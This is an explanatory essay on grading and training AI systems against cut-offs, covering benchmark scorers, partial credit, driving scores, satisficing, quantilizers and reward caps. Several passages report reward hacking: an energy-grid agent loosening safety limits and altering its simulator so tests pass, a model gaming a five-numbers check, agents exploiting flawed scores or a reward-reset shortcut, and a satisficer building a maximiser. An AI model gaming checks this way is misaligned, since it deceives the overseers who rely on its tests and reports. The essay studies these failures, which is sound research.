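First, an agent pursues a goal on the live servers, and the system records the steps that worked. A language model turns the record into a list of checkpoints. In one task, the agent must compare Apple, Microsoft and Google. One checkpoint requires a year of price history, which the agent can get from either of two tools. Others require quarterly earnings or balance sheets. The agent can usually meet the checkpoints in any order, unless one depends on another.

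How much freedom this gives depends on the length of the lists. Of the 4,651 checkpoints that require a tool, only 15.5% accept more than one. The researchers checked 67 of the alternatives by hand and found that all were equivalent. But they didn't measure how many equivalent tools the lists leave out, and those omissions cause false rejections.

Human annotators then reviewed the results of one of the stronger models:

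| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepted | 488 | 26 |
| Scorer rejected | 230 | 231 |

People agreed with 95% of the scorer's passes but would have accepted half of the runs it rejected. Overall, it rejected 32% of the runs people judged good and accepted 10% of those they judged bad. Kamiński and colleagues therefore treat the scores as lower bounds. They checked only one model this way, so it is unclear whether the scorer rejects as large a share of good runs from other models. If it rejects a larger share from models that take unusual routes, it could change the models' ranking as well as lower their scores.

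Incomplete lists probably explain only part of this. The researchers asked four language models to review 4,500 failed tool checkpoints and decide whether the agent had achieved the same effect in another way. Each model answered yes for only 5% to 6%, although it was instructed to answer no unless the evidence was clear. The rate was nearly 10% on tasks that deliberately offered similar tools on the same server.

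Valid solutions can also fail because the benchmark must give every model the same test. Live data change, so the benchmark replays recorded results and returns an error for any request that nobody recorded. An agent that finds a new, valid route therefore fails even if the list would have allowed it. An agent can also fail for asking a sensible clarifying question, much as it can on the Berkeley leaderboard.

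The scorer may look for certain words in the agent's final answer but doesn't otherwise judge it. An agent could fetch all the right figures, tell the user that the wrong company earned more, and still pass. Grading against the reference answers wouldn't reliably fix this, because annotators found only 79% of them fully correct.

### Is partial credit justified?

A scorer can also give partial credit for actions that are acceptable but not ideal. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) test agents on refund requests, forum moderation and Wikipedia edits, where the decisive evidence is on a page the agent has to find. They rank actions as optimal, acceptable or harmful. An exact match with the answer key earns 1 point, and a listed alternative earns 0.8.

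In the refund tasks, an agent that escalates a case to a person earns 0.8 if the key says to deny the request, because escalation also stops a fraudulent payment. If the key says to approve, escalating earns nothing, on the grounds that it disrupts a legitimate order. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a request is fraudulent:

| Action | Points if fraudulent | Points if legitimate | Expected score |
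|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Approve | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Escalate, as scored | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Escalate, with equal credit either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Under the actual rule, partial credit reduces the penalty for caution, but escalating is still always worse than denying when the only possible answer keys are "deny" and "approve". An agent that wanted a high score would therefore never escalate just because it was unsure which of the two was right. It would escalate rather than deny only if it thought the key was more likely to be "escalate" than "deny".

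A score like 0.8 for escalating should reflect the burden of human review. If a correct decision is worth 1 point, and a human review subtracts 0.2 points and reliably leads to the correct decision, then escalating is worth 0.8. This applies to legitimate requests too, since the customer still gets the refund after a delay. An agent should then escalate whenever it is less than 80% sure of the correct decision. Giving zero for escalating a legitimate request would treat a delayed refund as equal to a refused one, but most customers would consider a refusal worse.

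Sakib and colleagues had people review 50 cases that had received partial credit, and the reviewers agreed that the alternative was acceptable in 94% of them. This supports the choice of bands but not the specific value of 0.8, because the result would have been the same with 0.5 or 0.9. The review also couldn't identify acceptable actions that got zero, because it covered only actions that got credit. A safer way to report benchmark results is to give the share of actions in each band. Developers can then apply their own weights, and readers can distinguish an agent that was right 40% of the time from one that escalated half of its cases and got the rest wrong.

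### Several rated references

A driving benchmark can't list every acceptable path, because a car can follow infinitely many slightly different ones. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the Rater Feedback Score, which compares a proposed path with three paths that people have rated. The dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a scooter rider falling into the road.

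For each situation, a model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths, and software narrows them down to about a dozen. Trained raters choose three and score them from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when problems combine. At least one path has to be good, and 6 is the minimum score for a safe and feasible path. The other two should show different behaviour and may be worse, so the three references aren't necessarily all acceptable solutions.

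Around each rated path is a region of tolerance, which the score checks at 3 and 5 seconds. For a path that starts at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or more, the limits are:

| Time | Sideways | Forwards or backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The limits shrink steadily at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second. To score a proposed path, divide its sideways error by the sideways limit and its forward or backward error by the other limit, and call the larger result *d*. If the rated path scored *s*, the proposed path gets

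*s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

Inside the region, *d* is at most 1 and the proposed path gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further tolerance width. The calculation takes the highest score from any of the three rated paths at 3 seconds and the highest at 5 seconds, then averages the two. If the average is below 4, it is raised to 4.

Take a path that is 1.2 tolerance widths from a trajectory rated 9 at both times, and far from the other two. At full speed, that could mean being 1.2 metres to one side after 3 seconds and 2.16 metres after 5. Its score is 9 × 0.1^0.2, or about 5.7. The table shows how quickly the score reaches the floor:

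| Distance in tolerance widths | Near a path rated 9 | Final score | Near a path rated 6 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |

The 5.7 is hard to interpret because it combines how good the nearest reference is with how far the proposed path is from it, and a reader can't separate the two afterwards. The score is just under the 6 that marks a safe path, but the proposed path is only somewhat different from a very good one, and nobody has judged it unsafe.

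A benchmark can wrongly reject a good solution that falls between its reference solutions. In one of the researchers' examples, raters had scored staying in the lane and changing lanes, and the model proposed a fast path between the two, which got a 4 because it wasn't close enough to either rated path. That score may be fair for a car that straddles two lanes. But if the rated paths were braking hard and not braking at all, gentle braking could be the best of the three choices and still be too far from both to score well.

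The regions also cause false acceptances, because their size doesn't depend on what is nearby. Suppose a path rated 9 passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare at the 5-second mark. A path 1.7 metres closer would hit the cyclist but still be inside the region, so it would also score 9 at that moment. The path between the two checks doesn't affect the score. And because each check uses the best reference separately, a path could match a swerve at 3 seconds and a straight course at 5, even if no sensible driver would combine them.

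A floor of 4 is a reasonable guess for a path that nobody has rated, since the path may be good or bad. But the floor also applies to a path that exactly matches one rated 0. A planner that gets 9 in 80% of situations and matches a path rated 0 in the rest averages 8.0, the same as a planner that gets 8 in every situation. Without the floor, the first planner would average 7.2. Hiding this difference is a serious loss of information for a dataset of emergencies, and reporting the share of situations scored below 6 alongside the average would recover some of it.

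Xu and colleagues compared the Rater Feedback Score with average distance error across 19 systems and found only a mild relationship. One system had among the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most. This shows that the two measure different things, but not that the rater score is right. A direct test would be to have people rate the new paths and compare their ratings with the formula's. The researchers instead showed that the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts, and they discussed nine examples. The best system they describe scored 7.99, but it was trained with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward, so some of its lead may come from learning quirks of the formula.

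### Training on many scored paths

The same idea can supply training data. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) start with one recorded path per scene, bend it smoothly in thousands of ways, and score each version in a simulator. A path gets zero if it causes a collision or any part of the car leaves the drivable area. Otherwise its score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. Good progress therefore can't make up for a crash. Under Waymo's basic deductions, by contrast, an otherwise perfect path with one safety violation would keep 8 points.

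About 49% of the altered paths in real scenes scored 100 and 34% scored zero. The researchers kept up to 32 distinct paths per scene that scored at least 95 and passed further checks, which gave them 2.6 million training targets for about 96,000 scenes. Their planner proposes 64 paths at once. During training, each target is paired with a different proposal, so the planner learns to cover several good options instead of proposing only paths close to the driver's. A separate part of the planner learns from both good and bad paths to predict each proposal's score and pick one.

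Adding the alternatives as targets for the proposals, with nothing else changed, raised the score of the chosen path from 93.8 to 94.4 and that of the best of the 64 proposals from 99.3 to 99.8. The planner therefore almost always had an excellent path available, and most of the remaining loss, over 5 points, came from choosing a different one. The final version scored 95.1, compared with 94.9 for the earlier system it builds on, and took about a quarter of the time to produce a plan. Score differences this small are uncertain because the researchers trained each version once and reported its best result on the benchmark.

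The acceptable set here is only as good as the simulator's scoring. In 55% of the scenes with alternatives, at least one scored higher than the human driver. But when the driver scored below 95, it was nearly always for making less progress, which may reflect caution. Even with full marks for everything else, a path needs a progress score of at least 0.88 to reach 95, so the method discards some slow but safe driving. The recorded traffic also doesn't react to the new path, and bending the driver's path can't produce a completely different manoeuvre.

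Training on acceptable paths one at a time also doesn't ensure that they fit together. In a harder test, adding simulated training scenes raised the overall score from 50.8 to 56.1, but a measure of consistency between successive plans in the simulated continuations fell from 70.6 to 32.3. A car that keeps switching between two good ways around an obstacle can be worse than one that sticks to either. As with the manager who gives Ana both seats, judging each decision separately misses whether the decisions work together.

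### Using human work as the cut-off

Nobody can write tests or set a tolerance for an animation or a product design. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses freelance projects that a professional has already completed. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The professional's work sets only the minimum quality, so a design that looks nothing like it can pass.

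The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%. Unlike a rating based on votes between models, these percentages don't change when a stronger competitor appears. The fixed human work also gives evaluators a constant reference as their expectations rise, which Chatbot Arena's voters lacked.

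The cut-off still varies from project to project. The AI can fail with work the client would have paid for if the freelancer was exceptional, or pass with work another client would send back if the freelancer was mediocre. The 58.7% of projects that Fable failed may therefore include some acceptable work as well as unusable work. Evaluators could distinguish these cases by judging whether the client should accept the work, separately from whether it matches the professional's. Because each project is either passed or failed, the index also gives no extra credit for work that far exceeds the professional's, which limits how well it can rank agents that both pass.

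## Does aiming for good enough avoid the harms of maximising?

A cut-off can determine what an AI system aims for, as well as how people grade it. Training usually pushes a learned score as high as possible. Past some point this causes over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure falls. A learned score contains errors, and the harder a system searches for the highest score, the more likely it is to find a response that scores well because of an error. Stopping at a cut-off should reduce this risk.

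Suppose the airline's assistant can send any of 1,000 replies, and a reward model gives 300 of them at least 7 out of 10. Of these, 299 are as good as their scores, which average 8.5. The other promises the passenger free flights for life. Nothing like it was in the reward model's training data, and the model gives it the highest score, though it is really worth −50. An assistant that always sends the top-scoring reply makes this promise every time. One that picks at random from the 300 makes it about once in 300 replies, and its replies are worth 8.3 on average. If the reward model had no such flaw, always sending the top-scoring reply would be better.

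Much of the protection here comes from picking a reply at random. An assistant that sent the first reply it found that scored at least 7 would still make the promise every time if its search started with a reply that made it.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an extreme case in which a very capable agent pursues a fixed goal that only roughly matches what its designer wants. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Causing a blackout takes skill, so an agent that made random changes would probably do little damage.

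Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, making such a goal safe would take an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences. One condition is that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, although they prove a similar result for groups of similar outcomes.

A cut-off alone doesn't help in this model. The proof allows ties, so it also covers a goal that values every outcome above a cut-off equally, as long as the agent breaks ties by looking only at outcomes. A penalty for straying from a safe starting behaviour, much like the distance penalty in RLHF, does help. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent with a weakly informative goal can then do better than the starting behaviour, if it doesn't pursue the goal too hard. Their theorem shows that a suitable goal and penalty exist, but not how to find them.

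### Maximising one objective and limiting the others

A developer can also maximise one objective and require the others only to be good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this version of Simon's satisficing to language models. Its method, SITAlign, steers a finished model as it writes, so a developer can change the cut-offs without retraining. For each token (a word or part of a word), SITAlign looks for the probabilities that maximise

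expected helpfulness − β × (distance from the starting model)

subject to

expected harmlessness ≥ cut-off

The expected values are the average scores that the finished response would get if the model continued from that token. Developers can choose other objectives and add more requirements. The solution multiplies each token's starting probability by

exp((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β)

and rescales the results. The weight λ is zero if the model meets the requirement anyway, and otherwise rises until it does. The cut-off therefore works by setting the weight in a weighted sum. Finding the exact weight for every token would be too slow, so SITAlign approximates it and may miss the cut-off slightly.

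To see whether a cut-off made sense, the researchers sampled responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored at least −12 to be harmless. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural cut-off, so −12 needs an outside check like this to give it meaning. But up to one in ten responses above the cut-off could still be harmful. The sampled model also wasn't aiming for high scores. A system steered towards −12 may reach it by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and then more of the responses above the cut-off would be harmful.

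The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximises a weighted sum of objectives. They measured the win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated the method's response at least as highly as the baseline model's. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's when the requirement was harmlessness, and about 10% higher when it was humour.

However, MOD did better on harmlessness and humour, so SITAlign's gain partly involves a trade-off. A weighted sum with less weight on harmlessness would make a similar trade-off. The researchers also chose the cut-off so that responses were at least as harmless as the baseline model's on half of the prompts, which means it was based on another model's performance rather than on a standard of acceptability.

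The requirement also applies only to an average. If 75% of the possible responses score −2 and 25% score −36, the average is −10.5, which meets a cut-off of −12 even though a quarter of the responses get the worst possible score. A developer who wants every response to pass would have to check each one after the model has written it.

Because SITAlign maximises helpfulness, it also shifts towards less harmless responses whenever they are more helpful, until average harmlessness falls to the cut-off. Only the distance penalty limits how far it raises the helpfulness score, so that score can still be over-optimised. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces this problem.

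### Choosing from the best of ordinary behaviour

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers, which limit how hard a system pursues its main objective. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designer trusts, such as what human staff would do. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it imitates the 10% of staff behaviour that looks best. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of the idea, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

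Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formula. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer gives it probability

*Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*) / *q*

if it is in the top fraction, and zero if it isn't. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

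Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*)*h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what the trusted distribution would cause.

Suppose one in 10,000 staff replies contains a promise that costs the airline $100,000, and no other reply does any harm, so the average harm per staff reply is $10. The table shows the worst case, in which the quantilizer ranks the promise above every other reply. The last column assumes that the estimated values of staff replies are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

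| Fraction *q* | Chance of the promise, at most | Expected harm, at most | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating staff) | 0.01% | $10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | $100 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 1% | $1,000 | 99.5 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | $100,000 | 99.995 |

Moving from imitation to *q* = 0.1 adds 45 points of value and allows ten times the harm. The next step allows another tenfold increase in harm but adds only 4.5 points.

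If the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful, a quantilizer gets the highest estimated value possible with the same guarantee. A method that made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution would exceed the limit on expected harm if all the harm came from that action. A quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

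The common practice of sampling sixteen responses and keeping the one the reward model ranks highest has a similar limit. A response can't be chosen unless the model samples it, and taking sixteen samples instead of one makes that at most sixteen times as likely. Expected harm therefore rises at most sixteenfold, however badly the reward model ranks the responses.

### Where the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that anything the estimates leave out can only be harmful. Carey shows that it extends to unmeasured benefits of limited size, but not to unlimited ones. For example, staff may spend an hour helping a distressed passenger, which sells nothing but does enough good that it may outweigh the harm of their pushy selling. A quantilizer that ranks actions by sales would drop the help and keep the pushy selling. If such benefits can be arbitrarily large, only imitating the staff guarantees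 a minimum level of performance.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A car earned points for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could earn them by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised these scores exploited the flaw every time, and quantilizers did better.

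Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of human players. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, even though it was the only task where the theory offers a guarantee. A small *q* also leaves little data to learn from, since 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four.

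The limit of 1/*q* applies to one choice at a time. If an agent quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as it would be for staff. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the factor to ten, but the designer needs a trusted distribution of whole plans. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that their behaviour depends heavily on the chosen distribution.

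### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still treats a higher estimated value as better. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agent tracks several quantities and aims to bring their expected totals into an acceptable set, which they call an aspiration. For example, if the aspiration is to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each, buying eleven would be as much of a failure as buying nine.

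The agent works out which expected totals it can still reach after each action, then carries its target into the next step. Suppose an agent only has to buy ten pieces of fruit on average. If it goes to a small shop first, it can end up with an average of 4 to 8, and if it goes to the market first, 9 to 16. It can go to the market and aim for 10, or toss a coin between the shop, aiming for 8, and the market, aiming for 12, which also averages 10. If it goes to the market aiming for 10 and buys 7, it then aims for 3 more. When chance affects what happens next, the agent sets a target for each possible result so that the expected total still matches the original target.

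Several policies usually meet the aspiration, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour cautious actions. A maximiser has this freedom only when several actions tie for the highest value.

The guarantee has the same weakness as SITAlign's requirement, because it applies only to averages. An agent that buys nothing half the time and 20 pieces the other half still averages ten. The method also needs an accurate model of an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. Finally, the target limits only the quantities the designer includes. An agent could buy exactly ten apples at the right price and still knock over the fruit stall, unless its cautious choice of actions happened to prevent that.

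### Would a satisficer build a maximiser?

Simon's definition of satisficing doesn't specify which acceptable option to choose. This hardly matters when a person is choosing among ordinary offers, but for a powerful AI system, the options that meet the cut-off may include very dangerous ones.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent aiming for good enough could reach its target by becoming a maximiser. He considers an agent that only needs its expected result to reach a certain level. A maximiser for the same goal would do at least as well on average, so an agent that can rewrite itself has a simple way to reach that level. An agent that can't rewrite itself might build a separate maximiser, which could keep running after the original agent has reached its target.

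In an example from a commenter on Armstrong's post, Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns that down. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the 9, and her expected total will be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

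Sally could avoid rewriting herself by deciding before the toss to refuse the 9, but then she would be acting exactly as a maximiser would. A satisficer that plans ahead will act this way whenever it can only just reach its target.

Another reply is to build the cut-off into the goal, so that Sally values 10 paperclips no more than 9. She then gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong points out that Sally is already a maximiser, with a bounded goal. She might count her nine paperclips over and over to become slightly more certain that they are all there. A goal with an upper limit as well, such as having between 8 and 11 paperclips, would at least give her a reason not to build something that makes as many as possible.

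Quantilizers address the objection differently, by specifying how to choose among the options. MIRI explains that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If one in a million trusted plans involves launching an unrestricted optimiser, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will do so at most one time in 10,000. This depends on such plans being rare in the trusted distribution. Airlines routinely run optimisation software to schedule crews, so launching an optimiser might not be rare in a distribution based on what their staff do.

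The objection applies only to systems that have such options. A program that picks one of sixteen draft replies can't build anything, but an agent that writes code and starts other agents might.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Developers who train with reinforcement learning can limit the reward instead of changing how the agent chooses. With the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the average of these factors under the starting policy. If rewards run from 0 to *B*, that average is at least 1, so no response becomes more than exp(*B*/β) times as likely as it was at the start. A quantilizer gives the same guarantee with 1/*q* in place of exp(*B*/β).

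The protection depends on β. With a maximum reward of 1, expected harm can rise by a factor of up to 7.4 when β is 0.5, but up to 22,000 when β is 0.1. At the values of β that developers typically use, a maximum of 1 would guarantee very little protection.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked which reward between 0 and *B* gives users the best average result when the developer knows how much users value each response. They proved that the best choice is a threshold reward, which gives *B* to responses valued above a cut-off and 0 to those below it. The cut-off for each prompt is the average value that the trained policy achieves on that prompt. The threshold reward exaggerates the difference between better and worse responses, which partly offsets how much the distance penalty holds the policy back.

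The five actions after the cancelled flight, which scored 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, show how the cut-off behaves. If the starting model chooses each action equally often, the best cut-offs are:

| exp(*B*/β) | Cut-off | Actions above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.695 | Morning flight, ask, evening flight |
| 20 | 0.837 | Morning flight, ask |
| 100 | 0.883 | Morning flight |

As the ceiling rises, the cut-off approaches the value of the best action. The cut-off doesn't mark which actions are acceptable, and a developer who trains on it is still maximising the average value.

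A tiny difference in score near the cut-off can flip the reward from 0 to *B*, so Wang and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth curve. They compared this with capping the score at *B*, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two ways of steering it as it writes. The table gives the average reward-model score before any cap or curve.

| Reward used for steering | Controlled decoding | Reward-guided search |
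|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Original score | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Capped score | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Smooth threshold | 3.37 | 3.40 |

The cap removed nearly all the benefit of controlled decoding but did no harm in reward-guided search. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the cap treating excellent responses the same as acceptable ones. They also report that capping reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

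That can't be the whole explanation, because a sharp threshold also gives every response above it the same reward, and they prove that this is optimal. The position of the cut-off probably matters too. The threshold adapts to each prompt, but the cap is the same number for every prompt, so it may remove all differences in reward on an easy prompt and none on a hard one. The smooth curve also preserves some of the differences that a cap removes.

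The scores in the table come from the same reward model that steered the responses, so they could partly reflect over-optimisation. But GPT-4 also rated the responses from the smooth threshold at least as good as those from the original score in 66.8% of comparisons on average.

### When the check leaves something out

A ceiling doesn't help if the reward omits part of what the user wants. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with added constraints that a program can check. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to give an explanation containing exactly five numbers. It replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check. Language models rated the quality of this reply at 2.0 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the constraint.

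Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations, and the quality of the answers fell sharply as the models learned to meet more constraints. They tried to prevent this by rewarding responses that were fairly likely under the original model, given the request alone. When they rewarded likelihood without an upper limit, the models produced repetitive text, which is very predictable but useless.

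Their solution, CALIF, uses a range instead. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF then measures how probable the model finds each answer, per token, as a reply to the request alone. The answer written with the constraints sets the lower limit and the other sets the upper limit. During training, a response that meets every constraint earns:

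| Probability of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the range | 1 |
| Within the range | 1.1 |
| Above the range | 0 |

Averaged over the five configurations, the results were:

| | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Trained on the check alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost more than half of the improvement in meeting constraints. Some of the lost improvement probably mattered little, since it came from answers like the five numbers. On three other instruction-following tests graded with detailed rubrics, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the check alone did so in 14.

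The range is only a proxy for quality. A correct answer to a simple question may be so predictable that it falls above the range and earns nothing, while a bad answer below the range still earns almost the full reward.

### A limited reward can still distract

If a shortcut can earn only a small, fixed amount, an agent should have little reason to pursue it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with small simulated agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents earned reward for relieving three artificial needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The total need *N* is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75, and each step's reward is the amount by which *N* falls. Over an episode of *T* steps, the rewards add up to

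(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*N*₁ − *N*₂) + … + (*N*ₜ₋₁ − *N*ₜ) = *N*₀ − *N*ₜ

with *t* = *T* at the end. This can't exceed 0.75, whatever the agent does.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 in matching runs without it. On a second task, agents learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

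The agents would have earned more reward by avoiding this failure. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal would have earned at least 1.46, after discounting later rewards slightly. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They pressed the reset on only 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, and their choices stayed close to random. One likely reason is that resetting the needs removed the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which had guided the other agents towards the goal.

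In one set of runs, agents with no need-based reward learned the task 11 times out of 20, while those with a need-based reward they could reset learned it once. The need-based reward helped when agents couldn't reset it, and all 20 of those runs succeeded.

These were small agents in a simple grid world, trained with one common algorithm, so the result may not carry over to language models. It does show that capping the reward from a shortcut isn't enough to make an agent learn the intended task. Penalising the agents for each reset worked much better. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did.

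## What is lost when acceptability becomes a ranking, and when a ranking becomes acceptability?

Developers often have one kind of record and need the other. A developer with pass/fail marks may need preference pairs to train a reward model, while one with a ranking may need to know which replies are good enough to send. Neither record contains all the information in the other, and the five airline actions show how much is missing from each.

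One ranking of the five fits six cut-offs, while the set of three acceptable actions fits twelve rankings. The gap grows quickly with more options:

| Options | Acceptable | Cut-offs that fit one ranking | Rankings that fit one acceptable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 14,400 |
| 20 | 10 | 21 | About 13 trillion |

By this count, a set leaves out far more than a ranking does. The missing order also takes more work to recover than the missing cut-off. An annotator who has ranked 20 replies can find the cut-off with at most five yes-or-no judgements, by starting near the middle and halving the range each time. An annotator who has only sorted the replies into ten good and ten bad may need 44 comparisons or more to rank all 20.

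But counting the missing facts gives them all equal weight. Much of what the set leaves out is trivial, such as whether an unprompted refund is worse than doing nothing. The ranking leaves out only the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable replies, but the assistant needs that cutoff to decide whether to send its best reply or call a person. A reward model's scores also lack the cutoff, because they have no fixed zero.

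A developer who turns a set of acceptable actions into preference pairs can avoid inventing preferences by using only pairs that match an acceptable action with an unacceptable one. With three acceptable actions and two unacceptable ones, six of the ten possible pairs qualify. The other four, such as the morning flight against the evening flight, need a tie-breaking rule. In the Malaysian study, such a rule probably produced most of one model's apparent lead.

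### "No noticeable difference" doesn't mean "equal"

Ordinal bands, where people put replies they can't tell apart in the same band, work as a compromise only if those replies form separate groups. The groups often overlap.

Suppose three replies have true scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and readers notice a difference only if it is greater than 1. They can't tell the first reply from the second, or the second from the third, but they can see that the third is better than the first. Putting all three in one band would hide a difference that readers can see, and splitting them into bands would separate replies that look the same to them. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, described this structure in 1956 and called it a semiorder.

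A developer who reads "no noticeable difference" as "equally good" would conclude that the first reply equals the second and the second equals the third, so the first equals the third. The readers' judgements contradict this. Scores with a threshold, as in Rao and Kupper's formula for ties, avoid the contradiction.

Forced choices can reveal even differences that readers don't notice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a reader who must choose between replies but perceives each score with a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, this reader picks the second reply over the first 66% of the time, and the third over the first 80% of the time. With enough choices, a developer could estimate both gaps, whereas a reader allowed to answer "can't tell" would report only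 the larger one. The estimate relies on the errors being random, so a habit that readers share, such as picking the longer reply, would distort it.

Unnoticed differences also add up. If a company releases ten updates to its assistant, each 0.6 points worse than the last, users may not notice any single change, but the assistant ends up 6 points worse. Testing each update against a fixed cut-off would catch this decline, which would be missed if each were tested only against the previous one.

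### Options that don't fit on one scale

The three replies have exact scores, and only the readers' perception is coarse. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that certain options have no common scale at all, even for someone who perceives them perfectly. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, considers a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, filled in so that neither seems better. The small-improvement argument then runs as follows:

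1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career still isn't better than the philosophical one.
4. The original careers are therefore not equally good, because improving one of two equally good options would make it better than the other.

*Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Luce himself published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later illustrated it with a lawyer and a clarinettist.

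A single reward can't represent these judgements. If philosophy scores 5, law must also score 5, since any other number would make one career better. The extra $1,000 then raises law to, say, 5.01, which ranks it above philosophy and contradicts the third step. Choosing different numbers doesn't help, because the problem is having one number per option. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the same point about AI agents that combine several objectives into one reward. Such a reward presupposes that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

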